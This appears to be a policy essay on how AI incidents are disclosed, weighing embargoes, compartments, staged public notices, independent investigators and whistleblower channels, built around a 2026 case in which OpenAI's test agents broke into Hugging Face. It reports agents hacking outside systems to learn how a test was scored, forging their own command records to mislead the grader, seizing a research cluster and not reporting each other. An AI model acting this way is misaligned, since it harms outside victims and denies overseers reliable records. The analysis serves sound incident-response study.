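*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (European Commission, 2026) sets the conditions under which a CSIRT may withhold or delay a report. Article 3 lets a CSIRT hold back all or part of a report because the information is sensitive. Article 4 lets it instead delay sending the report to one particular counterpart. This second power is unusual, and it is useful because a CSIRT with good reason to distrust one recipient can leave it out for a while and still warn the rest.

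For the most sensitive cases, the Act limits what even ENISA receives at first. According to the European Commission, ENISA gets general information about the product and the exploit, and is told that someone has invoked security grounds. A CSIRT would find it hard to bury a report completely, because ENISA still knows the report exists and can recommend full release if it thinks the risk is widespread.

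Another part of Article 16 is weaker because it lets a CSIRT that learned of the flaw through coordinated disclosure delay passing it on for as long as strictly necessary "and until consent for disclosure" by the parties involved. This comes close to letting the circle veto its own exposure, although the manufacturer may still notify voluntarily.

Reporting began less than three months ago, so it is too early to tell whether CSIRTs will use these powers sparingly. It is also unclear how well the Act fits AI incidents. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited when a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. If a lab's own test agents are the first to exploit a flaw in a supplier's product, as happened with Artifactory and may happen again, the supplier's lawyers could reasonably question whether a malicious actor was involved.

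### How compartments limit a leak and hide connections

Even a vetted circle may contain a leaker, so its members can split the information among themselves, as the lab's group did in the stolen-weights case. Each part, together with the people who share it, is called a compartment.

Suppose responders have 20 facts about an incident. They divide the facts equally among five compartments of four people each, and two coordinators see all 20. If one of the 22 people is leaking, and each is equally likely to be the leaker, the adversary will get about 27% of the facts on average. Without compartments, it would get all of them.

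The drawback of compartments is that fewer people can connect the facts. Twenty facts make 190 possible pairs, but only 30 fall inside a single compartment. Only the two coordinators can see both facts in the other 160 pairs, or 84%. If the important discovery depends on matching two facts, as it did with the stolen Hugging Face credentials, the coordinators will probably have to make it themselves.

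Organisations that don't talk to each other have the same problem. FIRST describes a flaw called httpoxy, which affected many programs for running websites. Someone discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it repeatedly, but each vendor had seen only its own part of the problem, and nobody investigated how widely the flaw applied until attackers' methods came to light in 2016. That investigation produced 14 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws.

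Responders can miss fewer matches between organisations' evidence if they choose the compartments carefully. One small team could receive every organisation's identifiers, such as account names, server names and hashes of stolen credentials, because these are the facts most likely to match. The team could compare them without learning the responders' plans. Those plans, such as which servers the responders are watching and when they will close them, would do the most damage in an intruder's hands. The team would still be a tempting target because its list would show an intruder which traces the responders had found, but a leak from it would not reveal the date of the eviction.

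### Rivals, outsiders and a circle that protects itself

The members of an AI circle compete with one another. FIRST lists deliberate withholding for competitive advantage among the reasons vendors fail to coordinate. O'Brien and colleagues found that fear of losing trade secrets and uncertainty about antitrust law had held back the exchange of test results between AI companies. The Forum's agreement addresses the legal uncertainty, and its limits on use should help with the competitive concerns, but those limits are hard to police. A lab that hears a rival's model has a new ability learns that the ability is achievable, and its researchers can't forget this when they return to their ordinary work.

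A coordinator can avoid some of this by sharing less. It could give every lab a list of traces to search for without revealing which lab had the incident, much as the first CERT warned sites in 1990 without naming the victim. The coordinator should also decide whom to exclude, because a rival could use that power to leave a competitor exposed. CERT/CC acknowledges that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they can't trust to cooperate.

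A more serious objection is that the circle may leave out the victim. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum. If OpenAI had recognised its agents' attack on 11 July and shared the news only under the agreement, five competitors would have known about the break-in before Hugging Face did. But this would misapply the principle, because only Hugging Face could replace its own credentials and close its own servers, which made it one of the parties able to fix the problem. A circle needs a standing rule that a victim joins as soon as the members identify it, even if nobody has vetted it. The members should notify the victim over an out-of-band channel.

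For people outside the circle, FIRST recommends considering a limited early notice. It gives the affected product, the worst that could happen and where to find advice, but no hint of how to exploit the flaw. On 28 April 2016, for example, the OpenSSL project announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May, giving users of its encryption software five days to get staff ready. This works less well when an intruder is still active, because even a vague notice might prompt the intruder to hide.

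The hardest objection to answer is that a captured circle can protect itself. Vetting can uncover a stolen identity or an insecure mail server, but it won't reveal an interest that all the members share. The Forum's members would all suffer if an incident led to strict regulation, so they might all prefer a quiet response. Adding a seventh AI company would not help, because it would probably want the same thing. The circle could keep extending its embargo, giving a respectable technical reason each time.

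A fixed expiry date makes that harder. The members set the date at the start, before they know how embarrassing the facts will be, and publication follows unless someone outside the circle agrees to an extension. Existing practice supports part of this. FIRST accepts an expired embargo or an unresponsive vendor as a reason for a coordinator to publish, and CERT/CC thinks publishing early can be better than silence once coordination has failed. In the invented case of the stolen weights, a 72-hour deadline for informing affected parties would have passed on Thursday morning. The cloud provider's other customers would then have learned that an intruder had used one of its engineers' accounts. Without a deadline, they would have relied on the provider to volunteer the news.

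The outside coordinator needs its own copy of the facts and the authority to publish without the members' consent. The members should not be able to dismiss it or cut its funding, so the Forum, which belongs to them, is a poor choice. CERT/CC has far more experience, but it depends on US government money and could face political pressure. FIRST advises choosing one lead coordinator to avoid confusion, which rules out giving two bodies the same job. A second body in another country could instead hold the key, the expiry date and an encrypted copy of the facts. It would take no part in the response, and would open and publish the file only if the date passed with no announcement and no written extension that it had accepted.

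## The case for early public warning

Until an embargo expires, people outside the group that knows about an incident depend on its members being honest. Supporters of early public warning want to avoid this dependence. They think that if responders can't tell which insiders are compromised or captured, telling everyone at once is safest. A public notice needs no vetted recipients or secret channel, and it can't be leaked.

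### What publication adds

Once news of an incident has spread, officials can't bury it and companies can't quietly extend the embargo. Publication also makes it easier to check a self-serving account against other evidence. On 21 July OpenAI said the attack used stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, whereas Hugging Face had said it began with a malicious dataset. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called the two attack paths "materially different". Each company had described part of the same attack, but readers could see that both accounts were incomplete.

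A public notice can also reach victims nobody has identified. When Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, two of them said they had not detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third, according to PBS. Anthropic knew whom to contact, but OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on sites whose owners no incident plan would have listed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that these included a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers.

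People outside the response network may also hold evidence that responders lack. Six independent investigators found ten of the websites that OpenAI's agents had used. One investigator, the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff, linked some of the activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had requested a single campus news address tens of thousands of times, and that these requests left their queries and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. DeGraff, who belonged to no response group, had found evidence that the key's owner needed a warning.

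The most valuable result of OpenAI's public announcement in July was that Anthropic, a competitor, discovered the three break-ins. The announcement prompted Anthropic to search existing records of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour, which it had not known to look for. OpenAI could have prompted the same search privately, since both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so this example does not prove that publication was necessary. The argument for publication is stronger for the website owners, because no private list would have included them.

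### The full-disclosure tradition

Computer security specialists have argued for decades about publishing software flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called open publication "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop giving attackers tools. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, accused Microsoft of trying to restrict the flow of information.

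Schneier made the case more fully in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), which defends publishing all the details of a flaw. In Schneier's account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and software companies ignored them because the flaws mostly hurt customers. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and companies dismissed them as "theoretical". Companies began to fix their products only when researchers published everything and the bad publicity became expensive. Schneier also argues that secrecy prevents customers from judging their own risk. He accepts that criminals learn the details at the same time as everyone else, but thinks the benefits usually far outweigh this.

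This history comes from one side of the argument and includes no figures. Marcus Ranum wrote an essay opposing Schneier's view, and a Microsoft engineer thought both men were at least partly wrong (*Attackers, Vuln Finders and Exploits*, Microsoft, 2007).

Schneier accepts giving the vendor a head start, but only while the researcher can still publish. Adam Shostack, another security specialist, had similarly argued in *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006) that the threat of full disclosure made vendors act. The difference between threatening to publish and publishing matters for AI incidents, because a threat can work while the dangerous details stay private.

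Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, observed that someone always has a reason to make an exception "in this one case". His examples were a transit authority, locksmiths and a maker of election machines. A group of responders that keeps extending its embargo would probably make a similar argument.

### Hugging Face's position

Hugging Face had argued for openness before the attack. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (April 2026) divides software security into detection, verification, coordination and the spread of fixes. A vendor that controls all four is a "single point of failure", because nobody else can see or repair the code. The company wanted open security reviews, published descriptions of likely threats and shared databases of flaws.

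After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, applied the same reasoning to incidents. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July quotes him as saying that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Four days later, he called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. According to TechSpot, he wanted the agents' complete traces, the records of each step they took, so that researchers would not have to rely on a company's summary. In an interview on 2 August, published in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he also called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by agents.

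Others also wanted more detail. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the public needed it to learn from the incident, and that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking. These requests came after the danger to Hugging Face had passed, so they support publishing a full account eventually rather than warning people early.

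Delangue didn't treat publication as a substitute for telling the government, and described both as more or less mandatory.

### Four levels of detail

A public warning can range from a single sentence to a complete record of the attack. Hugging Face's 16 July notice included something at each level of detail, but very little on detection.

| Level of detail | In Hugging Face's notice | Main risk of publishing it |
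|---|---|---|
| That an incident occurred | An AI agent had broken in; the company was still checking whether it had affected customers | The intruder learns that someone has noticed |
| How to detect it | Users should review recent activity on their accounts | The intruder learns which traces to hide |
| How to protect oneself | Users should replace their access tokens | The advice may hint at the weakness |
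| How it was done | A general description of the weaknesses, which the company had already fixed | Someone else copies the attack |

The case for early public warning is strongest when the warning leaves out how the attack was done. Announcing that an incident occurred is enough to stop anyone from hiding it. Victims need to know how to find the intruder and protect themselves, and outsiders with server logs need to know what to look for in them, but neither group needs instructions for repeating the attack.

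One objection to early public warning is that a lab could dismiss a vague warning about its agents, as companies dismissed warnings without details in the history Schneier describes. In *Faux Disclosure* (2006), Schneier shared an essay criticising two researchers for showing a video of an attack on an Apple laptop and calling it disclosure.

Detection advice addresses much of this concern. If the notice describes traces that the agents leave, other organisations can search their own logs for them, and a match is hard to dismiss as theoretical. The outside body that enforces a circle's expiry date could also hold the remaining details and publish them if the lab denies the incident or fails to repair the flaw. This would preserve the threat of publication, which Schneier and Shostack thought important.

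Companies can share full traces with researchers without releasing them to everyone. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let them examine how the agents had coordinated, but it could remove non-public information from their report. This is less transparent than Delangue wanted, although the investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

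Publishing the traces an attack leaves helps others detect it, but a precise list might also let a skilled reader reconstruct the attack. Someone who understands the flaw should therefore check the list before publication.

### Warning the adversary

A public warning alerts the intruder that someone has detected the intrusion. In the stolen-weights case, an announcement on Monday afternoon would have ruined the group's plan to watch the intruder for a day and then close every entry point at once.

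Hugging Face mostly avoided this problem. According to Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, three days before its notice. Agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, and they had internet access, so they could conceivably have read the notice. OpenAI reports no sign that they did. This is weak reassurance, because an intruder trying to stay hidden would have more reason to follow the news than these agents had.

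The objection that a public warning alerts the intruder is weaker when the response network itself is compromised, because an intruder who reads the responders' messages already knows they have noticed. Publishing at once is better if W is greater than (1 − p) × S, where W is the harm that an immediate warning would prevent, S is the harm from losing the advantage of surprise, and p is the chance that the intruder already knows. If p is 10%, W must be more than 90% of S. If p is 70%, W must be more than 30% of S.

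Responders can't measure any of these quantities precisely, and p may change during the response. In the stolen-weights case, the group at first had good reason to suspect the intruder knew about the investigation. After the members moved to clean phones, the intruder probably couldn't read their new plans, so secrecy became useful again. The best time for a general warning was therefore just after they had closed all four ways in. If agents are attacking outsiders who could protect themselves if warned, waiting even a day is much harder to defend.

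### Imitation and panic

Culp's worry about arming attackers applies mainly to descriptions of how an attack works. A bare notice can still show others that an attack is possible, and some of them will try it. But withholding the notice would not keep this secret for long, because OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. Defenders need to prepare for those models whether or not anyone publishes a warning.

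July's evidence suggests that the public may be more likely to ignore a warning than to panic over it. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people were ready to acknowledge what the attack implied, though this is one columnist's impression, and the column discloses that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic. Thailand's national CERT passed on Hugging Face's warning in *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (ThaiCERT, 2026), dated 21 July, but the page's counter shows only 155 views.

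A false alarm can still waste a lot of work. Replacing an access token takes a few minutes, so it is reasonable to recommend this on fairly thin evidence. Asking hospitals to disconnect a server needs much better evidence, because disconnecting it could hurt patients. People will also stop following public warnings if the warnings are often wrong.

### What the first accounts got wrong

Early notices contain errors because investigators are still working. Several of the first accounts in 2026 underestimated the incidents. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and relied on an AI agent, which missed a fourth break-in that dated from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more break-ins. In its July notice, Anthropic had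 sensibly described the three incidents as its "current understanding".

The companies also had to revise their explanations of why the agents had acted. OpenAI first said the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR and Redwood Research later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, moving the answers somewhere safer would not have removed their main reason for attacking. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that Anthropic's September assessment contradicts what it had published in July. By September, Anthropic acknowledged that its models' actions had included "biased reasoning", so it could no longer blame everything on a faulty test setup.

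The errors most likely to hurt someone were about bystanders. After reports that OpenAI's agents had also got into Modal, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, had to explain that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet. Willison (2026) quotes him denying that Modal's own platform had been compromised. Dubach records that on 30 July Hugging Face also corrected its account of third parties to say that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test.

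Hugging Face could have made a worse mistake by naming a culprit in its first notice. Delangue told CBS News that a cyberattack makes people think of nation states and hacker groups, not a prominent American company. Accusing a foreign government would have seemed plausible but been wrong. In the invented case, naming the support engineer on Tuesday would have meant accusing someone whose password had been stolen.

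However, Hugging Face's advice to replace access tokens was still right after these corrections, since it was useful whoever the attacker was and whatever the motive. That is a good reason to put protective advice in the first notice and leave out the attacker's identity unless readers need it to protect themselves.

### Notices in stages

Publishing in stages lets responders warn people before the investigation is complete. The first notice covers what happened, what readers should do, what investigators don't yet know and when the next update will come. Responders can publish detection advice once it would no longer help the intruder hide, and can withhold the attack method until the affected organisations have fixed the flaw.

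Dubach suggests labelling statements as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. "Assessed" means a named source has interpreted the evidence and explained its reasons. Dubach also argues that a dated correction isn't a failure of public reporting, but silently changing a claim would be. OpenAI did this fairly well in July, when it put dated updates above its original announcement and left the old text in place.

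The lab in the stolen-weights case could publish its first notice at 14:30 on Tuesday, half an hour after the eviction:

- **Confirmed:** An intruder copied part of an unreleased AI model. A support account at our cloud provider was among the ways in.
- **Assessed:** We think we have closed every way in, because we found four and have seen no activity since.
- **Unknown:** Who the intruder is, how it got the account, and whether it reached the provider's other customers.
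- **Advice:** Customers of this provider should review and restrict its support access.
- **Next update:** Wednesday at noon.

The real notice would have to name the provider, because its customers couldn't follow the advice otherwise. The provider might lose business over a theft it didn't commit, and the lab might be wrong that it had closed every way in. But the other customers would get the warning almost two days before the 72-hour deadline, when they might still have something to protect.

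## The case for several independent channels

When the lab in the stolen-weights case publishes its Tuesday notice, readers have to rely on the lab for every fact in it, however many people the notice reaches. Supporters of several independent channels want at least two parties to be able to notice an incident, judge how serious it is and tell others, so that none of these steps depends on a single party.

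One party often fills all three roles. On 27 June OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, OpenAI's staff decided that the test could continue, and nobody outside the company heard about it for weeks. In the stolen-weights case, the group learned from the company that ran the group chat, which had no part in the response, that somebody had misused the support engineer's account, so it didn't have to take the cloud provider's word for it.

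### What makes a channel independent

Two channels are independent if whatever breaks or corrupts one leaves the other working. Whoever runs the second channel needs their own data, or at least a way to check that the data they receive is complete. They need funding that won't stop when they publish bad news, and staff who don't answer to the first channel's managers. They also need their own infrastructure, including email, cloud accounts and AI models.

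One shared dependency can undo most of the benefit of having several channels. If three channels each have an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If all three also rely on one email provider, and there is a 2% chance that an intruder controls it, the chance of losing all three rises to about 2.1%. Adding a fourth channel on the same provider only lowers the chance of losing every channel to about 2.0%. Moving one of the original three to a different provider instead lowers it to about 0.3%, if that channel's total risk stays at 10%.

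Such dependencies are easy to miss. Two news outlets may quote the same official, and two AI monitors may be copies of one model. A company that searches its own records with its own AI is hardly a second channel. Anthropic had records of all four of its models' break-ins, one of them since January, but noticed none until outsiders gave it a reason to look, first through OpenAI's July announcement and then through the need to collect transcripts for METR. In both cases the outsiders helped before they had analysed anything.

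### How many reporters are enough

Let *f* be the largest number of parties that might be compromised or captured. The number of parties needed depends on the goal.

| Goal | Parties needed | If one may be bad |
|---|---|---|
| At least one honest report | f + 1 | 2 |
| More honest reports than dishonest ones | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| All honest parties make the same decision, using unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 |

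If one of two reporters is bad, the recipient still gets an honest report but may not know which one it is. That can be enough if the honest report includes where to look and the recipient can check. If one of three reporters is bad, the recipient can go with the majority, as long as the honest reporters saw the same thing.

The last row covers a harder problem, in which there is no trusted recipient and the parties must agree among themselves. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined generals around a city who must all attack or all retreat, although some may be traitors. They proved that if messages are unsigned, no method is guaranteed to work unless more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

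To see why three parties are too few, suppose a lab tells a cloud provider and an agency either to isolate a server or to wait. The provider and the agency then tell each other what the lab said. Consider two situations:

- The agency is bad. The lab tells both to isolate the server, but the agency claims that the lab told it to wait.
- The lab is bad. It tells the provider to isolate the server and the agency to wait, and the agency passes this on truthfully.

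The provider receives exactly the same messages in both situations. If the agency is bad, the provider should follow the honest lab and isolate the server. Since it can't tell the situations apart, it must also isolate the server when the lab is bad. By the same reasoning, the agency follows what the lab told it and waits, so the two honest parties do opposite things.

Adding a forensic firm solves this. The provider, the agency and the firm each tell the other two what the lab said, and each follows the majority of the three versions it has. If the lab tells two of them to isolate the server and one to wait, all three end up with two versions that say to isolate it and one that says to wait, so they all isolate it. If the firm lies, the provider and the agency each still have two correct versions, one from the lab and one from each other, against the firm's false one.

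Signatures reduce the number of parties needed. If the lab signs its instructions with a cryptographic key, the agency can't misquote them. Recipients who compare their instructions will find out if the lab has sent contradictory ones. Three parties are then enough even if one is compromised, so responders who exchange keys at a drill may not need to find a fourth.

OpenAI's agents also began signing important messages on the message board after one of them posted under another's name by mistake on 13 July. METR and Redwood Research counted 429 signed messages and 19 agents that published keys. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

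The analogy with people fails in several ways. The proof takes the number of bad parties, *f*, as given, but responders don't know how many of their colleagues are bad. If four parties each have an independent 10% chance of being bad, there is a 5% chance that at least two are, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. The method also replaces a missing message with a default answer, whereas a colleague who doesn't reply may be asleep. People can be honest about a break-in but evasive about their own part in it. A signature shows who sent a message but not whether it is true.

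Most importantly, honest people can be wrong, as Hugging Face was when it first guessed what kind of model had attacked it. Three honest people who haven't seen the logs shouldn't outvote one who has. Voting makes more sense for approving an action, such as a shutdown, than for establishing what happened.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made an unusually detailed attempt at a second account of the July intrusion. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

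OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, OpenAI's safeguards, and its handling of the incident. The decision on 27 June to let the test run fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered it.

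The visits show how much investigators can miss when somebody else selects the evidence. On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more, and the full contents of the message board only late on the last day. The investigators told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, they picked messages at random from the board and tried to trace them to the agents that wrote them. They succeeded for only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

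For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected with a simple text search. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author. They learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their own records. Nothing suggests OpenAI hid this. It had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which was a reasonable way to start. But if the investigators had stopped after the two days first planned, their report would have left out one of its most important findings.

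### What the agents did to their records

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. At least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their commands, because they expected the grader to check how they had found an answer. Working together, agents found a way to make the record show one command when the computer had run another. The investigators found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

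All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". Agents also tried to alter older entries, but the investigators saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded by 13 July. They couldn't rule out subtler tampering. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents already had administrator rights over the cluster it ran on, so they could have changed messages beforehand.

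Like OpenAI's own reviewers, Redwood Research and METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. But a false entry misleads an investigator whether or not it was meant to deceive. In July, even comparing the transcripts with the victim's server logs would have been only a partial check, because the agents had also broken into the victim's servers.

The agents also failed to report each other. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A lab could at least give its agents a way to report each other, though it would be unwise to depend on them using it.

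### How independent the investigation was

| Requirement | What the investigators had | What still depended on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and the main message board | OpenAI supplied all of it |
| Funding | No fee | About $400,000 of free computing credits |
| Staff | Their own employers | Invitations to future investigations |
| Infrastructure | Their own methods of analysis | OpenAI's premises and models |

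The most worrying dependency is the choice of model. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, though about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators wrote that they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Another developer's model would probably have made different mistakes, and it would have had less reason to side with the agents. The investigators couldn't question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

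Critics of the terms objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow. They also objected to calling an investigation independent when the company under investigation can edit the result. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, when the private version had more than a hundred. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. The investigators knew that a bad experience might put companies off inviting outsiders. They admit that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

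OpenAI calls the investigation independent and says in its technical report that the work informed its own analysis. Its conduct partly supports the claim of independence. It invited the investigators back twice after they complained of gaps, and let them interview nine researchers at a busy time. It also switched off safety filters that had hindered the investigation, which were of the same general kind as those that had obstructed Hugging Face. In its summary of the work, Redwood Research calls the access an excellent precedent.

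Both descriptions are partly right. The investigators reached their own conclusions from evidence that OpenAI controlled, and tested how complete that evidence was. Their account of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July deserves a good deal of trust. But OpenAI is still the only source on why its staff missed the warnings. It said in August that it was still reviewing those decisions itself.

### Auditors and accident boards

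An auditor whose terms were agreed in advance wouldn't have to negotiate access during an emergency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts regularly check AI companies' claims about safety and security, and carry out extra reviews after serious incidents. Auditors could change the scope of a review as problems emerged. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, got the full one, so that someone besides the company's managers would know what the managers had removed.

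Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their independence by disclosing financial ties and observing a waiting period when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could take away their accreditation. The paper describes four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels aren't feasible yet, so a careful audit today could still miss something that a company was determined to hide. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR, so they have an interest in the idea, although admitting that the best audits aren't yet possible does little to promote them.

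Others would go further and give investigators powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation, whose decisions it may need to criticise. The board can demand documents and testimony, and it takes charge of the wreckage, but it can't punish anyone or ground an aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines supply expertise under its supervision, but their lawyers can't take part. Federal law bars the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct it.

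An AI accident board with these powers could have chosen its own dates, copied OpenAI's logs and asked about 27 June. But accident investigations often take a year or more, and a board has to know that there was an accident. People notice when an airliner crashes, but they learned about OpenAI's agents from OpenAI. A board would assess incidents independently but would need other people to report what happened.

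### Employees as a channel

A lab's own staff are often the first people able to report an incident. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal route and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But an anonymous form offers little protection if it runs on a network that an intruder or an AI agent can read, so employees need a route that works from a private phone.

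The law's list of recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, is broader in that it can protect people who go public if they have good reason to think that somebody may destroy the evidence or that the authority may be colluding with the offender.

In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The news came out on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

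OpenAI says an investigation found breaches of clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It gave no details of what each person had done.

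Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, replied that they had acted within its norms at the time. Each has given a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked for its removal and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
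- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

They also denied leaking to the press. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has an interest in not appearing to punish people for helping an outside investigator. Both accounts could be partly true. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, so Korbak could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to do his job.

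But the dismissals may weaken the channel even if OpenAI was justified. Other employees can't tell from its public explanation what they are allowed to say to an outside investigator, so the safest choice is to say very little. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked the chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed.

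Part of the remedy is to have clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which Korbak and colleagues ask for and a company could write before the next incident. An investigator should also have at least two contacts who report to different managers, and a right to be told promptly if the company removes one. Altman promised on 12 September to give evaluators lasting access like that of employees. This would make them less dependent on a single contact, though OpenAI could still withdraw the access.

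### Chernobyl and unofficial disease reports

Observers outside an organisation can detect an incident without being invited in or tipped off by an insider. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. A reactor at Chernobyl had exploded more than two days earlier, and the Soviet government had announced nothing. Forsmark's managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and evacuated workers. Then other Swedish stations measured the same rise in radiation, and the wind and the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a Soviet reactor. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident, but the government admitted it that evening.

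A single alarm could have meant a local leak, and it took readings from other stations to rule that out. Finland had detected raised radiation before Sweden did, but a civil servants' strike delayed the response and announcement. A detector is useful as a channel only if someone is free to act on its readings.

For AI, the equivalent outside detectors are victims, cloud providers and website owners, whose logs may show an agent's activity before its developer admits anything. They hold their own data, so they don't need confidential information from the lab. But they can miss incidents, because an agent may leave no trace outside the lab, whereas radioactive dust crossed the border whatever the Soviet government wanted. No outside detector would have shown the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July, and catching that kind of incident requires a witness inside the lab.

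Outside witnesses also need someone who is required to assess their reports. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the World Health Organization (WHO) may use reports from sources other than governments, such as doctors and news outlets, and must assess them. It then asks the country concerned to verify the event, and the country has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on this point because it would let the Under Secretary ignore reports from the public.

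An AI authority could follow the same steps by taking a victim's report, asking each likely lab for an answer within a day, and warning others if a lab refused. The procedure has limits, as the start of the Covid-19 pandemic showed. The WHO picked up reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, asked China about them the next day, and received information from Chinese officials on 3 January. It had no power to inspect hospitals or laboratories itself. An authority that relied on a lab's answer would have the same problem, and in July OpenAI might have honestly replied that it knew of no connection.

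### Cost, conflicting accounts and spies

More channels take more money and staff time. METR and Redwood Research needed three skilled people, $400,000 of computing and the time of OpenAI staff who were still handling the incident. Reaching agreement also gets harder as the group grows. The original method for unsigned messages takes nine messages among four parties but 156 among seven, the minimum number of parties needed to cope with two bad ones. It makes sense to keep cheap channels, such as a phone line for victims and a second contact at each lab, open all the time and to save full investigations for serious incidents.

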